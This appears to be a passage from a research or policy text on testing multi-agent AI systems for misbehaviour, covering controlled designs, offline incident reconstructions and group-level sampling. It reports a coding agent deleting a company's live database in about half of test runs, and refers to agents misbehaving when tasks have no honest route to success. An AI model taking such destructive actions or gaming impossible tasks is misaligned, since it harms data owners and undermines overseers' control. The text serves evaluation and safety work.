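If agents misbehave as often in long runs alone as they do together, run length is enough to explain the misbehavior. If the rate first jumps when agents working alone read recorded messages, evaluators can test for it with little compute by planting such messages in single runs. Only a difference between runs with recorded messages and runs with live agents would be evidence that concurrency itself has an effect. Running every condition with both solvable and impossible tasks would show whether these effects depend on the agents having no honest way to succeed.

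Wang and colleagues have shown that evaluators can rebuild incidents safely by making two offline copies of each that differ only in the suspected cause. In one pair, a coding agent's tests use a company's live database in the first copy and a temporary database in the second. Current models deleted the live data in about half of the runs with the first copy and in none of the 15 runs with the second. Across all the reconstructions, five models made the original mistake in 18–33% of runs with the suspected cause present and in at most 1% of runs without it.

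The group conditions need many separate groups, because 1,200 agents on one message board are only one example of how a group behaves. A developer could run 20 groups of 16 agents and compare the groups' average rates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the complete system over several rounds, with the agents set up as they will be in deployment. OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that the scaffold and instructions could change the result by a factor of 100, so the developer should repeat the group tests with the scaffold and instructions customers will use.
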